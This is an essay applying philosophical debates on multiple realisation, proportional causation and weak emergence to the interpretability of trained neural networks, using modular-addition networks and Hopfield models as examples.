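With 113 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite each other. But at frequency 1, two numbers 56 apart keep only 1.4% of the full signal. Such a network needs several frequencies so that pairs that nearly cancel on one circle don't on the others.

Whether the clock and the pizza perform the same function depends on what we count as the function. They give the same answers, but not the same 113 scores. Reordering the neurons, by contrast, leaves every score unchanged.

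One of Shapiro's arguments fits this uncomfortably well. He says that two mechanisms aren't different realisations of a function if they agree in everything relevant to it. If they differ in relevant ways, they are different kinds of thing, and hardly any laws will cover both. The few that do are "numbingly dull", such as that every mousetrap can catch mice. Mark Couch made a similar point in 2004 about the eyes of octopuses and primates. Both see, but their pigments, retinas and ways of focusing are different, so they differ in which light they respond to and how fast.

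Shapiro is right that the exact equivalences in networks are trivial and that the interesting difference comes with a difference in behaviour. But interesting generalisations remain. Clock and pizza networks both place the numbers on circles, and both combine several frequencies to separate the right answer from the others. In both, the scores are made up of the same cosines of $w_k(a+b-c)$. An experimenter can therefore predict that removing one of either network's main frequencies from its scores will do more damage than removing one it doesn't use. We can state all this in terms of angles and frequencies, but not by naming neurons or listing weights.

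Carl Gillett replied in 2003 that Shapiro's argument works only if a realised property and the property that realises it belong to the same object. He said Fodor had in mind parts that together give a property to the whole. Gillett's account fits a network better, because the weights belong to neurons and all the neurons together do the adding. But it still doesn't explain which differences between the parts matter.

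The common factor may also lie at a lower level. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chemical signalling pathway inside their cells to convert short-term memories into long-term ones, although their nervous systems look very different. A reductionist could likewise say that clock and pizza networks share a repeating pattern in the table of weights that represents the numbers. That is a fair reply, and it weakens any argument that infers from "different algorithms" that the networks have "nothing in common at the lower level". But the two tables may have no entries in common, and saying that they have the same kind of pattern requires the idea of a frequency.

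### Kim's jade

Kim accepts that mental states are multiply realised but argues that this counts against Fodor's view. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Millions of green samples seem to support the law "Jade is green". If we found that they were all jadeite, we would have no evidence about nephrite and would no longer think the general statement was well confirmed. A law should let us infer from the cases we have seen to those we haven't, and "Jade is green" doesn't let us infer from jadeite to nephrite.

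Kim says that if pain has different physical bases in humans and Martians, then it is like jade, which is a single name for two different minerals. Sharp pains at random intervals may make humans anxious, but that is because of how human brains are wired, so it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim argues that Fodor cannot say the list of physical bases is too mixed to appear in a law while insisting that pain, which is equivalent to the list, can appear in one. On Kim's view, psychology breaks up into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on.

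Kim's argument applies to networks that add modulo 113. In the clock formula, the score of the right answer is the same for every pair of numbers. A researcher who studied a hundred clock networks might therefore conclude that networks that add modulo 113 are about equally confident about all pairs. The first pizza network would refute this, since its confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Another hundred runs with new random starting weights wouldn't reveal the mistake if that design always led to the clock, just as more samples of jadeite wouldn't show whether a claim holds for all jade. This is a good reason for researchers to vary the design of networks, and not only their starting weights, before generalising about them.

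We can still have a reason to generalise from one network to another when their mechanisms differ, as long as we generalise about things that training controls. We can expect clock and pizza networks to agree in their answers because training pushed both towards the right ones. Nothing comparable pushed jadeite and nephrite towards being green. It is much less safe to generalise about how a network's confidence varies from one pair of inputs to another, or about what happens when someone deletes a neuron.

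Kim proposes reducing each kind of system separately, as physicists do with temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, it is a different average, and in a plasma it is different again. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists don't consider this a failure of reduction. A reductionist could similarly explain clock networks one way and pizza networks another.

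I think this is the best position available to a reductionist, but it has a weakness. We can tell a gas from a solid by what their molecules are doing, but to say which networks the clock explanation covers, we have to say which ones multiply sines and cosines. A design feature such as fixed attention might pick out roughly the right group. If none does, we need a higher-level concept to say where the reduction applies.

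### Is a list so bad?

Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, rejects Fodor's conclusion for the simpler reason that he sees nothing wrong with explanations that contain "or". Suppose that every network that has learned to add uses either the clock or the pizza, and that we can show from the weights why each gives the right answer. We can then derive that all these networks give the right answer, and Sober asks why such a derivation should fail to explain the general fact. A familiar law such as "water boils above 100 °C" is disjunctive too, because it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on.

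According to Sober, Fodor later replied that a disjunction is acceptable in a bridge law only if it also occurs in laws at its own level. The temperatures above 100 °C pass this test, while the physical forms of money presumably don't. Sober agrees that all those temperatures boil water by the same kind of process, but sees no reason why that should decide what counts as a law. I find the derivation explanatory as well. Its weak point for networks is the assumption that the list is complete, since finding two algorithms doesn't rule out a third. Sober would rightly say that this is a gap in our knowledge and not an objection to reduction in principle, but until the list is verified, the explanation is also only one in principle.

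He also points out that higher-level generalisations can hide important differences. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer because all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$, and that one is more dangerous than the other. The overall risk of cancer from smoking is then an average:

$$\Pr(\text{cancer}\mid\text{smoking}) = p_1\Pr(A_1\mid\text{smoking}) + p_2\Pr(A_2\mid\text{smoking})$$

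where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the risks from each carcinogen. If manufacturers switch from one to the other, the overall risk changes although neither carcinogen has become more or less dangerous.

The same could happen with networks. Suppose clock networks get 2% of answers wrong on a noisy version of the task and pizza networks get 10% wrong. If nine out of ten networks use the clock algorithm, the average error is 2.8%. If a new training method makes half of them use the pizza algorithm, the average error rises to 6%. Someone who knew only the original average could not have predicted this increase.

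Sober concludes that depth and breadth are both goals of science, and that preferring one to the other is a matter of taste. But the preference seems to be more than taste, because it can depend on what someone needs to know. Someone who needs to know whether a particular model will fail has a reason to want its details, while someone who needs to know what to expect from future models has a reason to want explanations that hold across models.

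### Fodor's answer

In passages from his 1997 reply to Kim, quoted in Barry Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009), Fodor says that the existence of sciences like economics shows that very different mechanisms do produce stable large-scale regularities. He doesn't try, in these passages, to find something physical that all pains share. He says that whether there are laws about pain depends on what the world is like, so we can't rule them out just because pains have different physical bases. He admits that he doesn't know why such regularities exist, or even how to think about the question.

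Loewer distinguishes two ways to read this. On the first, the laws of economics or psychology are additional to those of physics, so physics alone doesn't determine which generalisations are laws. Loewer takes this to be Fodor's view and finds it "immensely implausible". On the second, physics determines everything, but some of the resulting patterns can be recognised only with concepts that physics lacks. Only the second reading makes sense for neural networks, because the arithmetic fixes every output. That reading is enough to support the claim that explanations need higher-level concepts.

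Fodor's puzzle is also less puzzling for networks. Networks with different weights give the same answers because training adjusted each network until it gave those answers. But this doesn't explain why they would compute the answers in the same way, and the clock and pizza algorithms show that they sometimes don't.

### When the parts change and the algorithm stays

There is some evidence that algorithms often carry over from one set of components to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 papers on circuits in language models, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues. It summarises them as showing that the algorithms stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components that carried them out changed.

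How much this supports Fodor depends on the kind of change. If one attention head takes over a job from another head in the same layer, this may only be a reordering, which is the trivial kind of multiple realisation. If the job moves to another layer, or if three heads come to do what one head used to do, no reordering or rescaling connects the two arrangements. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint also applies, because an algorithm described in three short steps will still fit after almost any change, while a list of numbered heads will fit after almost none. For the comparison to be fair, the description of the algorithm must be specific enough that it could have been wrong about the later or larger model.

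Changes during training are especially awkward for Kim's proposal. He restricts each reduction to one type of physical structure and allows that a single individual may belong to different types at different times. If the components change while a model is training, then even one model needs several reductions, and we know from the algorithm that they are all about the same thing. Terence Horgan anticipated this in 1993, when he suggested that a single person's mental states might have many different physical bases, even given the structure of their nervous system at a single moment.

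Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that when they removed attention heads from a network, later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied from one input to another. This looks like a backup realisation of the same function, but because the compensation is only partial, the function may not be quite the same. Critics of multiple realisation have long raised a similar doubt about people who recover an ability after brain damage, who usually perform worse than before.

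The results so far suggest that an explanation of one trained network can fail to apply to another for several reasons. "Neuron 3 responds to frequency 14" is true of one network and may be false of the next simply because the neurons are numbered differently. "Some neurons respond to frequency 14" remains true if the neurons are renumbered, but not if the frequencies change. "The network multiplies sines and cosines" remains true if the frequencies change, but it is false of networks that use the pizza algorithm. Learned features seem to behave similarly. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into features, learn different individual features when trained independently, although the broader subspaces those features occupy recur.

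Someone who has explained a circuit in one version of a model can therefore use the algorithm as a hypothesis about what to look for in the next version. They still have to find the parts again and repeat the interventions. If the interventions fail, they may have chosen the wrong heads, or the new model may use a different algorithm.

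## Why more detail can make a worse explanation

Multiple realisation concerns different systems that do the same thing. Putnam also had an argument that needs only one system, a board with a square hole an inch across and a round hole an inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg disputes some of Putnam's arguments but quotes the point behind this one, which is that being able to deduce what a system does from a description of its elementary particles doesn't mean that the description explains it.

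Suppose the peg is a wooden cube 15/16 of an inch wide. The diagonal of its face is $\frac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33$ inches, which is too long for a one-inch circle. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, this is enough to explain why the peg gets stuck. The peg also contains well over $10^{23}$ atoms, and in principle a physicist could calculate the same result from their positions and the forces between them. But the calculation wouldn't single out the peg's width as what matters, and the physicist would have to redo it for a brass peg. The geometry applies to any rigid material, and we can also use it to work out that a peg would have to be no wider than about 0.71 inches to go through.

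Sober replied that the atomic details may not interest Putnam but may interest other people, for good reasons. For instance, they explain why the peg is rigid. The geometric explanation depends on that rigidity, which a peg made of butter would not have. The example also leaves it unclear whether the fault lies in the long calculation or in a reader who can't find the part that matters. To decide, we need a standard for how much detail an explanation should contain.

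### Scarlet, red and coloured

In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed a standard for how specific a cause should be, using the example of a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) compares three explanations. "Because the target was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Because the target was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. "Because the target was red" avoids both faults, and Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect.

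Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact definition. A property $C$ is proportional to an effect $E$ if

1. for any more general property that includes $C$, $E$ would not have happened if that property had been present without $C$, and
2. for any more specific version of $C$, $E$ would still have happened if $C$ had been present without that version.

"Red" meets both conditions, because the pigeon ignores coloured targets that aren't red and pecks at red targets that aren't scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first condition, because a red target in another shade would still have produced a peck. "Coloured" fails the second, because the pigeon would have ignored a coloured target that wasn't red.

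Lawrence Shapiro and Sober objected in 2012 that proportionality can't be a test of whether a causal claim is true. Suppose that $X = 3$ and $X = 22$ both produce $Y = 6$. Then 3 is more specific than it had to be, but it would be absurd to deny that $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He distinguishes claims that imply a dependence that doesn't exist, as with "coloured", from claims that leave out a real one, as with "scarlet". A claim that leaves something out can be true and still be a poor explanation. This distinction also partly answers Bontly, who argued in 2005 that proportionality is only a rule about how people talk, because whether the pigeon would have pecked at crimson doesn't depend on how anyone talks.

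According to Woodward, detail does not in itself make an explanation worse. He considers a table that lists every shade in the spectrum and whether the pigeon pecks at it. The table is longer than "red", but it represents the same dependence, so he counts it as equally good. "Scarlet" is worse because it gives detail about one shade but leaves out whether the pigeon pecks at the others.

A complete record of a network's activations on one prompt has the same fault. It is as specific as possible about that prompt, but it omits what the network would have done if anything had been different. The weights are more like the table of shades with its second column blank. We can fill in any row by running the network, but nobody has sorted the rows into red and not red.

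### When the rest makes no difference

Woodward calls the condition that makes the sorting possible conditional irrelevance, and he defines it in terms of interventions. Suppose that a higher-level variable $X$ and some lower-level variables $Y$ all make a difference to $E$. Then $Y$ is irrelevant to $E$, conditional on $X$, if, once an intervention has fixed $X$, no further intervention on $Y$ that leaves $X$ unchanged can change $E$. For example, once we fix the target's color as red, changing its shade of red doesn't affect the pigeon's response.

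Imagine a language model in which one direction across 4,096 neurons controls whether it answers in English or French. Let $n$ be the list of the neurons' activations and $v$ the list of coefficients that defines the direction, so that the activity along the direction is $z = v \cdot n$. Changing $z$ can change the language, and so can changing individual neurons. The neurons are irrelevant conditional on $z$ if any two lists of activations with the same $z$ lead to the same language, however much they differ otherwise:

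$$v \cdot n = v \cdot n' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{language}(n) = \text{language}(n')$$

Suppose only the first two neurons have non-zero coefficients, with $z = 0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$, and the model answers in French whenever $z$ is above 5. Activations of 10 and 0 give $z = 6$, so the model answers in French. Activations of 2 and 6 also give $z = 6$, so the answer is again in French. But if we start from 10 and 0 and lower the first neuron to 7, $z$ falls to 4.2 and the model switches to English. Each neuron affects the language of the answer only through its effect on $z$.

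Anthropic amplified a direction representing the Golden Gate Bridge and the model's output changed, which shows only that the direction makes a difference. To test conditional irrelevance, an experimenter has to hold the direction fixed and vary everything else, for example by replacing the rest of the activity with activity from unrelated prompts. Nanda and colleagues did part of this test when they set everything outside ten directions in the modular addition network to zero and found that it still gave the right answers. A full test would also vary the rest of the activity across other values.

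The result also depends on which effect we choose to explain. In the modular addition networks, 113 different pairs share each sum, and the answer depends only on the sum. For example, 60 + 70 and 61 + 69 both give 17. But in a pizza network, the score of the right answer varies with the distance between the two numbers, so pairs with the same sum can produce different scores.

Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realisation, because it requires every lower-level state that produces a given higher-level state to have the same effect. Even a gas doesn't quite meet this requirement, since a few extremely unusual arrangements of molecules would behave oddly at an ordinary temperature and pressure. Woodward therefore accepts weaker versions that hold for almost all arrangements or within a normal range.

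If even the weaker versions failed, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, called this predicament "model chaos". Physicists avoid it because processes at very different scales of length and energy are largely independent. Nothing guarantees that a trained network has a similar separation. If it doesn't, a simple higher-level explanation of it will be bad, and will correctly count as bad by Woodward's standard. He also expects many mixed cases. Facts about neurons probably matter to human behaviour even when we hold the psychological facts fixed, in which case an explanation that includes both is better than one that includes only psychology.

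Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than a lower-level one that someone had actually worked out. In 2010, Brad Weslake defended the stronger view that the ideal gas law gives a better explanation than quantum mechanics does, because the law would also hold in a world that obeyed Newton's physics. Woodward replies that the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this hardly makes it a deeper explanation of real gases. His reply is convincing, and it means that a higher-level explanation has to be justified by what it tells us about the system being explained.

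### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett considers description rather than causes. He prints six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by a program that draws five black bars and then adds varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that this method saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if the data have a description more efficient than the full listing, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

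He then turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, but only switch on and off. But someone who knows about gliders can predict that a glider heading southeast will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps if nothing gets in the way, without calculating any of the steps between.

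Length is a problematic test here because the rule and the starting position are already a very short description of everything that will ever happen on the grid, and unlike predictions about gliders, they have no exceptions. Thinking in terms of gliders mainly reduces the amount of calculation, rather than the length of the description. Dennett's most ambitious example relies on the same saving. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other such objects, on a grid of about $10^{13}$ cells. To predict its next move from the cells, we would have to update trillions of them hundreds of thousands of times. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one, though they would sometimes be wrong.

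Whether a description counts as short also depends on what it describes. The modular addition network's answers to all 12,769 pairs fit into about 87,000 bits. Its 227,000 weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 7.3 million bits, over 80 times more than the full list of answers, while the formula $a+b \bmod 113$ fits on one line. For a language model, the weights are far shorter than a list of the answers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Whether anything much shorter than the weights could describe a large model is a separate dispute.

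Dennett also allows two people to find different real patterns in the same data. Jones sees the bars and accepts the noise. Brown finds some order in the noise too, so he makes fewer errors but does more work. Both can get rich betting on the next dot. This tolerance makes sense for patterns in behaviour, but not for claims about mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same task, but described contradictory mechanisms. Both explanations might help predict the model's answers, but at least one must be wrong about how the model arrives at them.

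### Does the lower-level cause do all the work?

Kim's exclusion argument challenges all higher-level causes. Suppose the physical state of my brain was enough to make my arm move. If my decision to move it was something other than that physical state, the decision seems to have contributed nothing. The movement could have had two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two bullets at once, but it would be strange if every human action did. In the imaginary language model, the 4,096 activations are likewise enough to produce an answer in French, so $z$ may seem to do nothing.

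But $z$ is a weighted sum of the activations, not an additional force. "Lowering the first neuron from 10 to 7" and "lowering $z$ from 6 to 4.2" describe the same event. Yablo made a similar point about minds and brains. When a pigeon pecks at something scarlet, the scarlet and the red are not rival causes of the peck, because being scarlet is one way of being red. The exclusion argument is strong against strong emergence, which treats the higher-level cause as something extra, but much weaker against the claim that some true descriptions of a cause explain more than others.

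The argument would also prove too much, because transistors do the physical work in a chip and so would leave nothing for the neurons in the specification to do. The natural reply, and a good one, is that a neuron's activation on a given chip just is a certain state of the transistors. Anyone who accepts this can say the same about $z$.

List and Menzies reverse the exclusion argument. According to Woodward, they hold that a lower-level state is not the cause if the higher-level relation persists however the lower level realises it. They would have to deny that these particular activations caused the answer in French, which is hard to believe when changing one of them can change the answer. Tiehen (2011) argues in *Disproportional mental causation* that any account on which mental states compete with their physical realisers, including Yablo's, faces counterexamples, and recommends dropping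 the idea of competition. Woodward doesn't think either level excludes the other. Interventions on networks fit that view well, since researchers can change an output by changing single neurons or whole directions.

### Who chooses the variables?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that proportionality favours "red" only if someone has already chosen suitable variables. She criticises an earlier version of Woodward's account, which required the values of the cause to match the values of the effect. She imagines a variable with two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the match is perfect, and the account gives no reason to prefer "red".

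If we also required the variable to cover every way of producing the effect, the best explanation would be that the pigeon saw a red target, or got food, or felt a tickle on its chin, or received an electric shock to its cerebellum. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract cause "explanatory hypoxia", because they contain so little about what actually happened.

Woodward revised his account in response. He now says we should prefer whichever explanation shows more of the dependence that exists. The choice between scarlet and cyan shows less because it leaves out how the pigeon responds to maroon and green. The long list treats colour and tickling as one variable. Since a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to a tickle, we need separate variables to represent the difference.

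Both problems arise in research on networks. If an experimenter swaps activations between one English prompt and one French prompt, and the language of the answer switches, the experimenter has tested a variable with two values, like scarlet and cyan. Even if the result is reliable, we can't tell from it which of the thousands of differences between the two states mattered.

The other problem is harder to avoid. Let $V$ be 1 if the network is in any state that will lead to an answer in French, and 0 otherwise. Once we fix $V$, no further detail can affect the language of the answer. So $V$ satisfies conditional irrelevance, and we could define a similar variable for any output of any network. But $V$ doesn't explain why the network answers in French, because we defined it by that outcome. Molière mocked the same kind of explanation, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing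 power.

Woodward applies his standard only to explanations that someone can exhibit, which helps favor the direction over $V$. To find out whether a state belongs to $V$, we have to run the rest of the network and look at the answer, while the direction requires only 4,096 coefficients and a threshold. But this reason for favoring the direction assumes that the variable should be simple to specify in advance, and conditional irrelevance doesn't require that. Franklin-Hall is therefore right that conditional irrelevance isn't enough on its own.

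She considers two possible sources for it. One is a theory of which properties are natural, which she suspects would amount to copying what scientists already do. The other is a practical criterion, such as John Campbell's suggestion that we prefer variables we can manipulate. This could favour psychology over neuroscience, because it is easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Campbell's criterion is little help with neural networks, because researchers can set any internal quantity to any value.

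Angela Potochnik argued in 2010 that the right level of explanation depends on what the investigator wants to know. Franklin-Hall credits her with observing that rival scientific explanations often differ in subject as well as in detail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of neural networks and reject the idea of "One True Decomposition". For example, sparse autoencoders produce more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers usually treat this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model or detecting deception.

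Someone who asks why the imaginary model answered in French needs the direction, while someone who asks why it chose a particular French word may need something else. The choice of variables still isn't arbitrary, because once the question is fixed, the network determines which variables make the remaining detail irrelevant. The question can also introduce a new concept, in this case "French". A reductionist could try to replace that concept with a list of token sequences, but would need to know French to write the list.

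### Predicting without explaining

Philosophers often test these arguments by imagining a perfect predictor, a being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate what will happen next. We already have one for a neural network, because running the network gives its output for any input.

Woodward distinguishes claiming that an explanation exists in principle from producing it. Richard Feynman helped to create the theory that governs electrons, and presumably superconductivity follows from it. But in the mid-1950s he still said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on. Woodward compares this to the difference between saying a theorem has a proof and writing the proof down. He says the difference is objective, even if human limits affect which proofs we can write.

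A network is a harder case than superconductivity because we can run the calculation, which Feynman couldn't, and we can change any neuron and run it again. So we can use the predictor to answer questions about what would have happened, which is what Woodward wants from an explanation. But each run covers only one case. If we lower $n_1$ from 10 to 7 and the model switches to English, we don't learn from that run whether lowering $n_2$ would have done the same, or whether raising $n_2$ would have cancelled the change. We can run those cases too, but even a thousand runs give us no reason to expect anything in particular from the next one unless we have a hypothesis about what they have in common, such as that only $z$ matters.

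It is surprisingly hard to turn this into a score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue called co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation $T$ predicts a set of observations together than one by one:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid T)}{P(x_1 \mid T) \times \dots \times P(x_m \mid T)}$$

A perfect predictor gives every correct output a probability of 1, so it scores $\log 1 = 0$. The formula $a+b \bmod 113$ also predicts every answer with certainty and scores 0. The difference between them has to come from simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure separately, by the length of the explanation or of the shortest program that generates it.

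Even a being without our limits would need such hypotheses to explain why the model answered in French. A reductionist can object that it would not, because it could run every case, and Woodward concedes that the lower-level theory leaves out no facts about what would happen in any possible situation. But a list of $10^{94}$ runs would not identify what made the difference. To identify that, the being would have to work out which changes to the neurons matter and which cancel out, and it would then have found $z$.

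## Emergence: what it means and how it is measured

Many scientists would call a variable like $z$ emergent because it follows from what the neurons do but doesn't appear in a list of neurons. Some philosophers reserve the word for properties that don't follow from the parts at all, and AI researchers often use it for abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Evidence for emergence in one of these senses is often not evidence for emergence in the others.

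### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He calls it weakly emergent if those truths are only unexpected, given the lower-level rules. Gliders in the Game of Life are weakly emergent. They aren't part of the rules, but anyone can derive them by applying the rules to a starting position.

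Since people differ in what they expect, Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, offers a stricter test. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. One of his examples is the R pentomino, an arrangement of five cells in the Game of Life that grows irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

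Bedau says even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, so this has nothing to do with human weakness. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which tries to defend him, cites Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what we can derive is about knowledge rather than the system. Chalmers accepts that conclusion and calls emergence a psychological property.

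Running a network is a simulation in Bedau's sense, but simulation isn't always the only way to derive the result. We can use the clock algorithm to work out the modular addition network's answers without calculating the activity of its 512 neurons. By Bedau's definition, those answers are not weakly emergent, and neither is the position of an undisturbed glider after 4,000 steps. The dispute about explanation is mostly about cases like these, where a higher-level shortcut exists, and his definition excludes them. A broader definition suits the dispute better. It counts behaviour as weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but we can derive it only by simulation or with new variables.

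Bedau rejects strong emergence because it requires higher-level properties to influence the parts in a way that doesn't come from the parts themselves, which he finds "uncomfortably like magic". Its defenders also kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, then about 25 years old, which he takes as a sign that no active research depended on strong emergence.

When a network runs as a deterministic program, such an influence cannot affect its computation, because the arithmetic fixes every output. If a chip produced a different output, engineers would look for a fault or a difference in rounding. Even when a language model's word choice is partly random, Bedau would count the random numbers among the external conditions.

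Chalmers believes there is one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. But he distinguishes new qualities from new behaviour, and consciousness could be a new quality even if physical laws fixed everything a conscious creature did. On this view, someone who knew all the arithmetic in a network might be unable to deduce whether it had experiences, but could still deduce every word it produced.

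In a 1990 note he attached to the paper, Chalmers lists neural networks and the Game of Life as standard examples of weak emergence. In both, he says, simple parts combined in simple ways produce something complex. He contrasts them with a large program in COBOL, a business programming language, whose complexity comes from how a programmer organised it. A trained network falls in between, because its neurons are simple but its weights are as intricate as any program. The procedure that set those weights is simple, so training seems to be the step that produces complexity from something simple.

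### Reduction without reconstruction

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that we could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He thought that each level of complexity required new concepts, and that finding them was research as fundamental as particle physics.

His main example is symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics don't favour the pyramid over its mirror image, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has measured this flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and sugar molecules made by living things all spiral the same way and never flip.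 Large systems are usually found in states with less symmetry than the laws that govern them, which physicists call broken symmetry. It is also key to explaining superconductivity.

The modular addition network is a similar case. The task treats all 56 frequencies alike, yet each trained network came to use its own small set of them. Nobody could deduce that set from the task, the architecture and the training rule alone, because it also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

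Anderson also explains why a concept can be useful even when it doesn't strictly apply. Rigorously defining the shape of an atomic nucleus would require infinitely many particles, but real nuclei have at most a few hundred. Physicists still describe some nuclei as football-shaped because the description accounts for the energies they observe. The five cosines that explain 95% of the variance in the addition network's scores are the same sort of approximation.

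Anderson expected that building up from the parts would be almost impossible, but that taking a system apart would often be fruitful. The comparison with neural networks is limited because a training program builds them, and researchers struggle to take them apart. His argument therefore doesn't show that the weights are a bad place to start, although Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott draw on the science of complex systems to argue for studying networks from the top down. Anderson's argument still shows that we can trace every output to arithmetic without having the concepts we need to understand it.

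### When a higher level has dynamics of its own

A coarse-graining is a map that groups many lower-level states into one higher-level state. For example, "20 °C" groups a vast number of arrangements of air molecules. We can group states however we like, but a grouping has its own dynamics only if the next higher-level state depends on the current higher-level state alone.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays there. If we group states 1 to 3 as $A$ and call state 4 $B$, then $A$ always leads to $A$ and $B$ always leads to $B$. We can therefore predict whether the system will be in $A$ or $B$ next without knowing which of the three states in $A$ it is in now.

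Now suppose we group states 1 and 2 together, and states 3 and 4 together. From state 3, the system has a two-thirds chance of moving to the first group, but from state 4 it has none. The grouping discards this difference, so someone who knows only that the system is in the second group can't give a single correct probability for what happens next. They could make a better guess by remembering how long it has been there, because a long stay makes state 4 more likely.

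The condition that the first grouping meets, and the second doesn't, is that for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same group, and for every group $G$,

$$P(\text{next state is in } G \mid x) = P(\text{next state is in } G \mid x')$$

Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. Lumpability is a version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance that must hold at every step, not only for one chosen effect.

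*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses a far larger example, a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability $q$. Forty molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements. But if 30 are on the left, the chance that the left chamber loses one is $\frac{30}{40}q$, whichever 30 they are. So we need only the number on the left to predict how it will change.

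Rosas and colleagues also analyse a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose $n$ neurons are either on ($+1$) or off ($-1$) and repeatedly update one another. To store several patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$, one sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$. Let $X_i$ be the present state of neuron $i$. The overlap between the network's state and pattern $\mu$ is

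$$Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The total input to neuron $j$ then works out as $\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$. Once we know the overlaps, nothing else about the neurons' activity affects what happens next. If the network has 1,000 neurons and stores five patterns, five numbers do the work of 1,000.

Each overlap is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, just as $z$ was. However, the result depends on this network's weights being set by a formula that builds them entirely from the stored patterns. Training does not guarantee such a result, although some trained networks come close. In the modular addition network, the activity along ten directions nearly determines all 113 scores.

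Unlike these examples, a transformer also doesn't apply one rule repeatedly. Its layers take the place of time steps, and each has its own weights, so a grouping that works at one layer may fail at the next. In the imaginary language model, $z$ could determine the language of the answer while depending on many kinds of earlier activity, such as whether the user had asked for a translation. Then $z$ would explain the choice of language without having dynamics of its own.

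### Effective information

Lumpability tells us that we can leave the details out, but not whether we gain anything by doing so. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a higher-level description can be more informative about causes than the complete lower-level one. His measure, effective information, comes from an imaginary experiment. The experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the result reveals about the setting:

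$$EI = H(\text{all results}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} H(\text{results of setting } s)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If there are $k$ equally likely outcomes, it is $\log_2 k$.

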